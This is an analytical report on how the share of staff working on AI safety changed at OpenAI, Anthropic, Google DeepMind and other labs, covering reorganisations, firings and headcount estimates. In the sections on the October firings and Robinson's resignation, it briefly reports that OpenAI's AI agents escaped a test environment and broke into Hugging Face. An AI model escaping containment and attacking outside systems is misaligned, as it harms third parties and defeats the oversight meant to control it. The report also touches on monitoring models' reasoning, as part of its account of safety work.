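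Managers probably have some such influence, since they usually have a large say in pay, promotion and daily work, but there is little direct evidence from OpenAI. No public account describes a research manager overruling a safety objection since July. Axios relayed a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization", and an anonymous source told the Financial Times about "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. Both reports suggest that the reorganisation was going badly, but a reorganisation that made safety more independent could also go badly.

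The best evidence about budgets predates the reorganisation. The Superalignment team reportedly had trouble getting compute, which supports the critics' fear that research managers will put other work first. But the team had this trouble even though it was already separate. It needed a budget that those managers could not refuse, which would also help safety researchers in a merged department.

Before the merger, OpenAI's safety teams could advise against a launch but could not veto it. Even a fully independent Preparedness team would have had no veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards for powerful models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

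The board is a check outside the research department. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. But directors depend on what employees tell them. If research managers can soften an assessment before the board sees it, directors may approve something they would otherwise have stopped.

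Separating the work of making a model safer from the work of judging whether it is safe enough to release resolves much of the disagreement. People trying to make a model safer benefit from working beside its developers, while people judging it benefit from some distance. Companies commonly divide financial work this way, with accountants working inside departments and auditors reporting to the board. OpenAI could merge its safety research with model development and keep its risk assessments separate. But the reporting lines it has described place both under research executives, since the Preparedness specialists report to Jain, who reports to Glaese.

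### The October firings

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said at first that the researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

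The researchers replied in an open letter the following week. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a different explanation for each case:

- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said he had tried to follow the company's policies as they stood.
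- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. He said senior leaders knew about and supported this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

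They also denied leaking information for a news article about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that the researchers had "violated clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

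The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If so, an employee could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that managers considered obvious. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected to this silence. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he thought the type of information mattered a great deal in judging such a serious step.

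Korbak and colleagues worried mainly that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts, and did not blame the merger. If they are right, the firings weaken the case for merging, because safety staff who join a project early can influence it only if they feel able to speak. But fear would also silence a separate team, so this is a weak argument for going back to one.

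The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning monitorable, to set clear rules for working with outsiders, and to honour its promise to place independent evaluators inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR, but in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The evaluators can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. They may supply some of the independence that critics of the merger wanted. The evaluators do not affect the safety share because they are not employees.

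### Robinson's resignation

On 3 October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He thought the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing safety rule. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

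Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI worked by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were getting bigger as models became more capable. He called for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

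OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in July, when it concluded that the failures of its long-running model reinforced the value of releasing models in stages and learning from what went wrong. Both views fit that episode, because the company found the failures during limited use and fixed them. OpenAI's view fits the Hugging Face attack less well than Robinson's does, because an outside company had to deal with the consequences. If Robinson is right, neither merging nor separating the safety teams will help much unless OpenAI also slows down.

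### The effect on the number of safety staff

In May 2026 the board member Zico Kolter put OpenAI's safety headcount at about 200, and the company is not known to have published a figure since. The departures that made the news between July and early October included Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal, Robinson, the three fired researchers and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Even if Kolter had counted all eight of these people and OpenAI replaced none of them, safety's share of 4,500 employees would have fallen only from 4.4% to 4.3%. Hiring about 180 people outside safety would have lowered the share by the same amount, and OpenAI's plan for 2026 meant adding that many people roughly every two weeks.

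A merger could change the count much more without anyone leaving. For example, a company of 2,000 employees might have 40 people working full time on safety and 60 developing models. If it merges the two groups and each of the 100 then spends 40% of the week on safety, the total amount of safety work stays the same, because 100 people at 40% work as many hours as 40 people at 100%. A year later, with deadlines approaching, the average might fall to 30%.

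| Who counts as safety staff | Before the merger | After the merger | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people who work full time on safety | 40 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Everyone, in proportion to time spent on safety | 40 (2%) | 40 (2%) | 30 (1.5%) |
| Anyone who does some safety work | 40 (2%) | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |

On a day when the amount of safety work did not change, a critic could say that the company had eliminated its safety staff, and the company could say that it had more than doubled them. Neither claim would reflect the later loss of a quarter of that work, which shows up only when each person is counted in proportion to the time they spend on safety.

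The same number of hours spent on safety may produce different results depending on how they are divided among staff. A specialist who works only on interpretability will probably get further than several people who each give it two days a week. But a hundred developers who understand safety problems may avoid mistakes that forty specialists would never have heard about.

The Future of Life Institute's survey only partly solves the problem. Its full-time equivalents would give 40 after the merger, but it counts each person only in their main team, so a company whose safety staff are now in a research team could reasonably answer zero.

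Kolter's figure for OpenAI covered named teams, as The Verge Today reported. Repeating his count today might give much the same answer, since safety systems still has a head and OpenAI says Preparedness still exists. But if the Financial Times was right, some Preparedness specialists now work in teams that have other responsibilities. If there were 20 of them, leaving them out would lower the count to 180 and the share of 4,500 employees from 4.4% to 4%. OpenAI could also raise the count by including everyone who reports to its vice president of research and safety. An outsider would need to know how much time and compute went to each project to tell whether the amount of safety work had changed, and OpenAI publishes neither.

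## Anthropic: did a company founded for safety keep its share?

Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 5,300 in September 2026. It would have needed about 62 times as many safety staff to keep safety's share of its workforce the same. That share probably fell, but Anthropic is not known to have published the size of any safety team, so estimates of how far it fell depend heavily on which researchers count as safety staff.

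### The move from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020, and 14 colleagues eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by Guo, Ao and others from the investment firm Contrary. The split reportedly followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei later said the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute, but that compute alone would not give them good values, so somebody also had to work on alignment.

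The people who left OpenAI therefore did not all come from its safety team, and some had helped build its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Guo and colleagues give the previous jobs of four of the 15. Chris Olah worked on interpretability, which is core safety work. Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark was policy director, so both probably belong in a broad count of safety staff. Dario Amodei supervised research of every kind. The core count is therefore at least one, and the broad count, which includes Olah, is at least three. The true numbers were probably higher, because the jobs of the other 11 are missing.

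Their move is an example of transfer, in which safety staff leave one developer for another. If OpenAI grew steadily from 113 employees in 2018 to 375 in early 2023, it had about 200 at the end of 2020. The table is based on an invented figure of 20 safety staff among them and the assumption that all 15 people moved at once.

| Safety staff among the 15 who left | OpenAI afterwards | Anthropic at first | Both together |
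| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 of 185 (10.3%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 3 | 17 of 185 (9.2%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 10 | 10 of 185 (5.4%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

The departures lowered OpenAI's safety share only if safety staff were more common among the 15 people who left than in the company as a whole, which would require at least two of the 15 to be safety staff. If only Olah counted as safety staff, the share would have risen slightly.

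The combined number stays at 20 until one of the companies hires more safety staff. If OpenAI had then trained ten newcomers to replace the ten who left, the two companies would have had 30 safety staff between them. If it had recruited the ten from another developer, that developer would have lost them instead. Jan Leike, for example, has been counted among the staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but he adds only one person to the industry's total. People also move from Anthropic to OpenAI, as OpenAI's head of preparedness did in early 2026.

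### Total staff from 2021 to 2026

| Date | Total staff | Net new staff per month since the previous figure | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | At least 15 once all had arrived | | Moves from OpenAI, Guo and colleagues |
| January 2023 | 85 | | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 300 | About 20 | The Information |
| November 2024 | About 950 | About 55 | Amodei, quoted by Guo and colleagues |
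| Late 2025 | About 2,500 | About 120 | A personal blog |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 | About 310 | Reported total |

No total headcount for 2022 is available, and the one indirect figure conflicts with the table. Guo and colleagues also give a headcount of 1,097 "as of 2025" and call it a 471% increase since 2022, which implies about 190 employees that year. The Information reported 85 employees at the start of 2023. The lower number is more believable, because it came from the site's own reporting and fits its finding that staff more than tripled during 2023. The difference affects the early safety share, since 16 safety staff would be 19% of 85 employees but only 8% of 190.

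The 1,097 figure probably dates from early 2025, a month or two after Amodei's 950. The only source for the end of 2025 is Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the blog in the table. It would be a weak source on its own, but assuming steady growth between November 2024 and September 2026 gives about 2,600 for the same date.

Revenue data also roughly support the figure of 5,300 employees. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the year to September, which comes to $35 billion for 5,300 employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up about 45% from the previous quarter, so the last two quarters brought in about $28.4 billion. That leaves $6.6 billion for the two quarters before them, which is plausible for a company growing so fast. With 4,000 employees, revenue for the whole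 year would be only $26.4 billion, less than the total for the last two quarters.

In late 2024 Amodei said that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality, explaining that "talent density beats talent mass." But by 2026 the company was adding more people every month than it had employed in total at the end of 2023.

The 85 positions Anthropic had in early 2023 are now only 1.6% of its total, and more than half of all its positions were added after 2025. Its current safety share therefore depends mostly on whom it hired in 2026, when its job listings shifted towards sales.

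### What is known about the safety teams

According to Guo and colleagues, Anthropic listed four research teams as of February 2026: Interpretability, Alignment, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team. The Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous capabilities, so it belongs in the core count with Interpretability and Alignment. Societal Impacts is harder to place because research on whether models discriminate could count as broad safety work, while research on AI and jobs normally would not.

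Anthropic also has staff who build safeguards, and the newsletter analysis of job listings found it advertising for many more of them around the end of 2025. If the company filled those jobs, its broad share has held up better than its core share, and a growing part of its safety staff protects current products.

The company's senior appointments give some idea of how it grew. In May 2024 it hired Leike to lead a new safety team, along with its first chief financial officer and a head of product. In 2025 it added its first chief commercial officer and a managing director for its international business, and announced plans to triple its staff outside the United States. The safety side was gaining people, including some of the best known in the field, but the commercial side was being built from almost nothing and needed far more.

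Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within one week in February. At a company with at least 2,500 employees, one resignation lowers the safety share by at most 0.04 percentage points. Ordinary hiring lowers it much more. If 200 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees work on safety and the company adds 310 people in a month, none of them in safety, the share falls from 3.8% to 3.6%, as much as if about a dozen safety staff had resigned.

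The closest figure for the size of the safety teams is Parmy Olson's rough estimate of 373 safety staff at four labs in 2026. The title of her column names Anthropic, so it was presumably one of the four. Even if all 373 worked there, they would be 7% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026, or 15% of its staff at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had half of them, its share would be between 3.5% and 7.5%. These percentages depend on Olson's estimate, and an outsider could easily miss people whose job titles don't mention safety.

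### Is all of Anthropic's research safety research?

Counting everyone at Anthropic as safety staff would give a share of 100% in every year, which couldn't show whether the company's priorities have changed. There are reasons to count that way, though. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, which, taken literally, might make everyone there safety staff, including its salespeople. And if a careful company at the front of the industry makes the whole industry more careful, then everybody who keeps it there is helping.

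Counting only the researchers is more reasonable. Much of Anthropic's work on making Claude safe is also work on making it useful. One example is constitutional AI, a training method it introduced in December 2022. Researchers write a list of principles and train a model on examples of following them. They then build a second model that judges answers by the same principles, and use its judgements to train the first model further. Amodei said that the AI judge does work that human contractors used to do.

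The method makes chatbots cheaper to train and lets outsiders read the values the developer was aiming for. Guo and colleagues write that it improved harmlessness more than helpfulness, which supports calling it safety research. The evidence is more mixed for Anthropic's earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models safer but left them as capable as before, or possibly more so. A researcher on either project could honestly claim to work on safety, and so could a colleague who trains the large models that interpretability researchers study.

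But the same reasoning applies to OpenAI. Its researchers helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and used it to build ChatGPT, and the company's charter also commits it to safe AI. If all of Anthropic's researchers count as safety staff, all of OpenAI's must too, and the measure then no longer separates safety from the rest of AI research.

Anthropic's list of research teams can also make safety's share of its research look larger than it is. All four teams work on safety or something close to it, but Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable models, so it must also employ people to make them more capable. Companies tend to keep that work secret, so the research the public sees is mostly about safety.

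A count of named teams avoids both problems, because outsiders can compare it with Zico Kolter's list of teams at OpenAI and it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the company is for. It leaves out people in the training teams who spend much of their time on Claude's values, but that error is probably acceptable for tracking safety's share, as long as the count covers the same teams each year. The best count would weight everyone by the time they spend on safety, but only Anthropic could produce it.

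The next table applies each definition to the people who came from OpenAI and to the company in September 2026. The people from OpenAI were never the whole staff, so their percentages are only a rough guide to how the company started.

| Who counts as safety staff | Among the 15 from OpenAI | Among 5,300 in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core safety staff | At least 1 (7%) | No count found; at most 373 (7%) on Olson's estimate |
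| Broad safety staff | At least 3 (20%) | No count found; 233 would match OpenAI's 4.4% |
| All researchers | Most of the group | Roughly 640 to 1,000 (12% to 19%) |
| Everyone | 15 (100%) | 5,300 (100%) |

The range for researchers is illustrative. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's openings in March 2026, and 12% of its 5,300 employees is about 640 people. That is probably too low, because the company used to hire a larger proportion of researchers. If half of the 950 employees in November 2024 were researchers, and 12% of the 4,350 added since then are, the total is about 1,000.

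### How far the share probably fell

Even if all of Anthropic's research counted as safety research, its safety share would still have fallen by more than half. In January 2023 the company had not yet released Claude to the public and had little to sell, so researchers and the engineers working with them were presumably a majority of its 85 employees. They now seem to be fewer than one in five.

Measured by named teams, whether safety's share of Anthropic's staff fell depends on how many of its 85 employees at the start of 2023 were safety staff. If all 373 people in Olson's estimate worked at Anthropic, and should be compared with its 5,300 employees in September 2026, the share fell if at least six of the 85 were safety staff. If the company was only half that size when she counted, the minimum is 12. If her estimate was far too low and Anthropic had 1,000 safety staff in September 2026,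 the minimum is 17.

Anthropic very likely had more than six safety staff. By then it had published its research on training harmless assistants and on constitutional AI, and Olah was working on interpretability. It probably also had more than 17, though this is less certain under a strict definition because people in a small lab often divide their time. Somebody who spent three days a week on alignment and two on building Claude would not count as full-time safety staff. As the company grew, it could hire specialists. A core count might therefore start surprisingly low and miss some of the decline in safety's share.

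Anthropic's safety share could have fallen sharply and still be higher than its rivals'. If 30% of its employees worked on safety in 2023 and 8% do now, the share has fallen by almost three quarters but is still nearly twice OpenAI's 4.4%. Anthropic would need 233 safety staff, broadly defined, to match that 4.4%. It would be odd for a company with its reputation to have fewer, but no public data show that it has more.

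The number of safety staff at Anthropic has almost certainly risen a great deal, whatever happened to the share. Even a safety staff of 100 today would be larger than the whole company was at the start of 2023.

### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely, partly to see how seriously the company takes safety. His ten main conclusions include no safety headcount or budget. The filing seems to give neither, since he would probably have mentioned either one.

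Anthropic tells investors that its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force the company to cut safety staff, though none of these arrangements sets a minimum for them.

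Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. Fried reported computing commitments of $637 billion, or about $120 million for each current employee, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. The contracts run for years and require minimum payments even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers pay only for what they use and can leave. About a quarter of its revenue comes from five customers. Anthropic therefore has to keep selling and has a strong reason to hire salespeople. According to Mowshowitz, it also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, which gives it a reason to put more into capability research.

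Lack of money does not explain a low safety share. Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3 million (around $3 million) each in 2025. At that rate, 1,000 more safety researchers would cost Anthropic $3 billion a year, and it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. As at OpenAI, finding enough people with the right training would probably be harder than paying them.

According to the filing, between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. At that rate, these customers would have brought in $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion in the third quarter alone. Effective enforcement will reduce this income. Fried added that some outside experts think much of the misuse is distillation, in which a rival queries a model a huge number of times to train its own. Stopping distillation protects Anthropic's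 business at least as much as it protects the public, so counting everyone who works on it as safety staff would be generous.

Readers of the prospectus disagree about its tone. Fried thought Anthropic wanted every investor to know its product could threaten humanity's existence. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus mentioned that danger only briefly and played down how much the company would give up for safety. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of how committed Anthropic is to safety.

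Anthropic's staff had already grown 62-fold by September 2026, two months before its shares began trading, so going public can't have caused the dilution of safety's share of resources up to that point. The founders, who had left OpenAI partly over safety, were in charge throughout. Going public may still test the company's commitment to safety, as critics cited by NPR said it would.

The listing could affect who applies for safety jobs. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. That movement includes effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. People in the movement have encouraged engineers to work at Anthropic. If they stop, the company may find it harder to recruit core safety researchers just as its growth requires more of them.

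Anthropic has started to publish other figures about itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of its research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The three do not include the number of people working on safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like these.

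## Google DeepMind: a growing safety team in a much larger organisation

In August 2024 Google DeepMind's main team for severe risks from advanced AI had between 30 and 50 people, nearly twice as many as at the start of 2023. DeepMind as a whole seems to have grown at about the same rate, so the team's share of staff stayed at roughly 1%, close to the share who worked on safety in 2016. The team's size since then is not public, but its share has more likely fallen than risen.

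### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined lab. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis presented the merger as a way to make faster progress and to build more capable systems safely. According to *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), people inside Google saw it as an emergency response to the company's failure to produce a competitive consumer AI product.

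There are no reliable headcounts for the two labs just before they merged. The Information reported in March 2025 that Hassabis oversaw about 5,600 people, up from 2,500 two years before. March 2023 was a month before the merger, so the 2,500 could be DeepMind alone or the new combined unit. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimates in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) that DeepMind had 1,917 employees in 2023.

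Suppose, for illustration, that DeepMind had 1,900 employees, including 20 core safety staff, and that Brain added 600 people, none of whom worked on safety, bringing the total to 2,500. Safety's share of DeepMind's staff would have fallen immediately from 1.1% to 0.8%. Its share of all Google staff would have stayed the same, because nobody had joined Google, left it or changed jobs. Brain would have needed six or seven safety researchers to prevent the fall at DeepMind.

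When safety's share falls because a company has absorbed another lab, the fall is weak evidence about the company's priorities, since it reflects choices that other managers made years earlier. It would be stronger evidence if the company had hired 600 people itself and none of them worked on safety, because its own managers would have made that choice.

The merger barely shows in the accounts of DeepMind's UK company. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, states that other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet, employ DeepMind's workforce. The *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 repeats this and describes the merger as having had "no impact on the operations of the company". It also reports that staff and related costs rose by 22% that year, to £1,012 million. But costs are a poor guide to headcount here too. Administrative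 expenses fell by £244 million in 2022, mainly because of lower staff costs, including pay in shares, yet nothing suggests that DeepMind lost a fifth of its people.

### One organisation for safety

In February 2024 Google DeepMind grouped its safety teams into an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, under Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at Berkeley. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) compared it with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which closed three months later. Dragan's organisation had a wider remit. By that summer it had three parts:

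- the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which works on severe harms from more advanced AI
- Gemini Safety, which trains the current Gemini models to behave safely
- Voices of All in Alignment, which works on aligning models with people who hold different values and viewpoints

Dragan told TechCrunch that she wanted models to understand human preferences better, resist attacks and "know what they don't know".

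Putting existing teams under one leader doesn't add safety staff, so comparing the AGI safety team of 2023 with the whole organisation of 2024 would show a large increase that was mostly reclassification. The size of the whole organisation is not public, so it is impossible to calculate a broad share for Google DeepMind like OpenAI's 4.4%.

Two months later, Robson (2024) reported in *Google merges DeepMind and Research teams in latest AI push* that Google's Responsible AI teams would also move into the unit from Google Research, to be closer to where the company builds its models. Google combined the two divisions' model-building teams as well.

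Moves like these can push the broad and core shares in opposite directions. In a hypothetical unit of 4,000 people, 100 are broad safety staff, 40 of whom do core work. If 100 responsible-AI staff and 300 model builders join from elsewhere in Google, the broad share rises from 2.5% to 4.5% (200 of 4,400) and the core share falls from 1% to 0.9% (40 of 4,400), even though the number of people working on safety across Google hasn't changed.

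### How fast the safety team grew

The AGI Safety and Alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. At those rates, it was about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023 (1.39 × 1.37).

The figures cover only this team, whose work then included interpretability, dangerous-capability tests and methods for supervising AI that is better than people at a task. They leave out Gemini Safety and most work on present-day harms. When asked how large the team was, one member said any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. He had picked one boundary to calculate the growth rates and expected others to give similar results. Applying those rates backwards gives a team of 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

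If Google DeepMind grew steadily between The Information's totals of 2,500 and 5,600 people, it had about 4,400 in August 2024, 1.8 times as many as in March 2023. The safety team also grew 1.8-fold over those 17 months, assuming its growth within 2023 was steady.

| Date | Safety team | Total staff | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2016 (DeepMind) | 3 to 4 | 350 to 400 | 0.8% to 1.1% |
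| March 2023 | 17 to 28 | 2,500 | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| August 2024 | 30 to 50 | About 4,400 | 0.7% to 1.1% |

The data are too uncertain to establish so close a match between the safety team's growth and DeepMind's. Total staff grew unevenly because whole teams moved in from elsewhere in Google, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot. If most of them came after August 2024, the total was below 4,400 that month and safety's share had risen. By Revelio Labs' count, DeepMind took about three years to double, so the safety team grew faster than the company. If the 2,500 figure excluded Brain, the merged unit started larger and grew more slowly than the table implies, so safety's share rose after the merger.

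So the share probably held or rose slightly between the merger and August 2024. Its similarity to the 2016 share is partly luck, since both counts are rough and the work had changed a good deal. Still, DeepMind and its successor had grown at least elevenfold and the safety team about as much, which is better than most accounts of the period suggest.

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 people at OpenAI still worked on AGI safety in late August 2024, or 1.0% of its staff, down from 3.3% in January. Google DeepMind had two or three times as many people working on AGI safety, and they made up a similar share of its staff. On a like-for-like basis, its share was probably lower than OpenAI's, because its staff total leaves out most of the people who sell Gemini.

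The team's complaint was also different from Superalignment's. In early 2025 it told applicants that its main shortage was people and that none of its projects was short of compute. It guessed that increasing staff by a given percentage would be about ten times as valuable as increasing compute by the same percentage. A recruiting team has a reason to sound well supplied, but no obvious reason to rank people so far above compute unless it believes this.

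### Three denominators

Google DeepMind's safety team can be measured as a share of at least three groups, whereas an independent lab has an obvious total to use. Google DeepMind is part of a larger company, which *Google DeepMind After the Merger* puts at 180,000 people.

| Denominator | Size | The 30 to 50 people as a percentage | Change from spring 2023 to August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
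| Google DeepMind | About 4,400 | 0.7% to 1.1% | Level, or slightly up |
| Everyone working on Gemini | 1,000 (invented) | 3% to 5% | Down, if Gemini's staff grew more than about 1.7-fold |
| All of Google | About 180,000 | 0.02% to 0.03% | Up by about three quarters, if Google's total hardly changed |

The same team therefore held its share, lost ground or gained a great deal, depending on the denominator.

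Google does not publish a headcount for Gemini. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* describes the company assigning hundreds of engineers from both labs to the project at the start. If there were 500 of them in April 2023, the safety team grew more slowly than the project if the project passed about 860 people within 16 months. Google was racing to catch up with ChatGPT and could easily have expanded the project that much.

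Gemini's staff do not include the AGI safety team, so the team's 30 to 50 people can be given as a ratio to Gemini's staff but not as a share of them. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day problems because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Calculating the share of Gemini's staff who work on safety would require the number of people in Gemini Safety, which is not public.

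There is a case for measuring the safety team against all of Google's staff, because the team led the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, which applies to the whole company. In a sense, 30 to 50 people were responsible for managing the most severe risks from anything Google might release. But by this measure, safety's share would rise if Google laid off a thousand people in advertising, even though no model would be safer.

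Google DeepMind itself is the least bad choice for comparisons with OpenAI or Anthropic, although, unlike them, it does not include salespeople. It also includes scientists who have little to do with Gemini, such as those working on biology, and its boundary changes whenever Google reorganises, as it did in 2023 and 2024.

### From August 2024 to 2026

The total for 2026 is much less certain than the earlier ones. *Google DeepMind After the Merger*, published in March 2026, gives 7,600 people, while Revelio Labs gives 4,013 for the same month. Forty safety researchers would be 0.5% of the first figure and 1.0% of the second. Revelio Labs lists its count under DeepMind Technologies, a UK company whose accounts show no direct employees, so it is presumably counting people who name DeepMind as their employer and would miss those who write "Google". The higher figure fits better with The Information's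 5,600 a year earlier, although it comes from a weaker source.

If Google DeepMind did have 7,600 people, the AGI safety team would have needed 52 to 86 members to make up the same share of staff as in August 2024. It would have had to grow by about 40% a year, roughly as fast as it did in 2023.

The few available clues suggest slower growth. The team recruited in early 2025, but described the round as a small fraction of its overall size and did not expect to hold another public one that year. According to Wiblin's summary of his December 2025 interview with Rohin Shah, who leads the team, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies were growing very fast, so Google DeepMind could still have been hiring quite a lot. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised jobs across all of the team's areas, but again did not give its size. The team's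 share is somewhat more likely to have fallen than not after August 2024.

The team's headcount has also become a worse measure of how much safety work Google does. In 2024 the team did much of the work on severe risks itself, but by July 2026 that work involved "a huge number of teams across Google", according to Shah and Farquhar. One example is probes, which are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Researchers can develop a probe on their own, but putting one into Gemini means changing many of the systems that run the model, which other teams own. Google's security staff have also helped build monitoring for the AI agents that the company uses internally.

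Shah told Wiblin that his team mostly knew what to do, and that the hard part was getting it into a product with perhaps a hundred other requirements. The team therefore wanted more software engineers, and people content to do the obvious thing and finish it. Some of its researchers now work closely with the Gemini teams because they think today's models have become similar enough to the future models they worry about.

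Google's safety staff have therefore become hard to count, for much the same reason as OpenAI's after its reorganisation. People outside the named safety team do a growing amount of the work, and most engineers who help install a probe presumably spend only a little of their time on safety.

Google headcounts also leave out the outside researchers the team supervises. In the year to early 2025, about ten members of the team supervised some 50 people who did not work for Google, at least as many as the whole team had employed the previous summer. These outside researchers produced about 25 papers.

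The unit became less independent in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He did not take the chief executive title, and he reports to Google's chief executive. The person who runs the safety team's unit day to day is now also responsible for finishing Gemini. If Google moves more of its product teams into the unit, safety's share of it will fall again, even if nobody leaves the safety team.

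## Layoffs, closures and near-absent teams: Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team. By the end of that year it counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, up from nearly 350 in the spring. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 without giving staff numbers. xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff for most of 2025.

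### When is a reorganisation a cut?

Companies tend to call the end of a safety team a reorganisation, and critics tend to call it a cut. Three questions help to settle which it was:

- Did the number of people doing the work fall, counting the whole company and not just the closed team?
- Did the work itself continue, such as the tests, reviews or research that the team used to produce?
- Did anyone take over the team's authority to set rules, demand changes or delay a launch?

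A company has only rearranged its staff if as many people still do safety work as before. It has made a cut if fewer people do that work, or nobody does, even if everyone still has a job.

Authority is the hardest of the three to check, and the safety share doesn't measure it. A ten-person team that can delay a launch counts the same as one that can only give advice.

The answers can also change after the announcement, so the same questions are worth asking again a year later. When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in 2024, it planned to reassign the members, but about half of them reportedly left.

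### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team, as part of layoffs of 10,000 people across the company.

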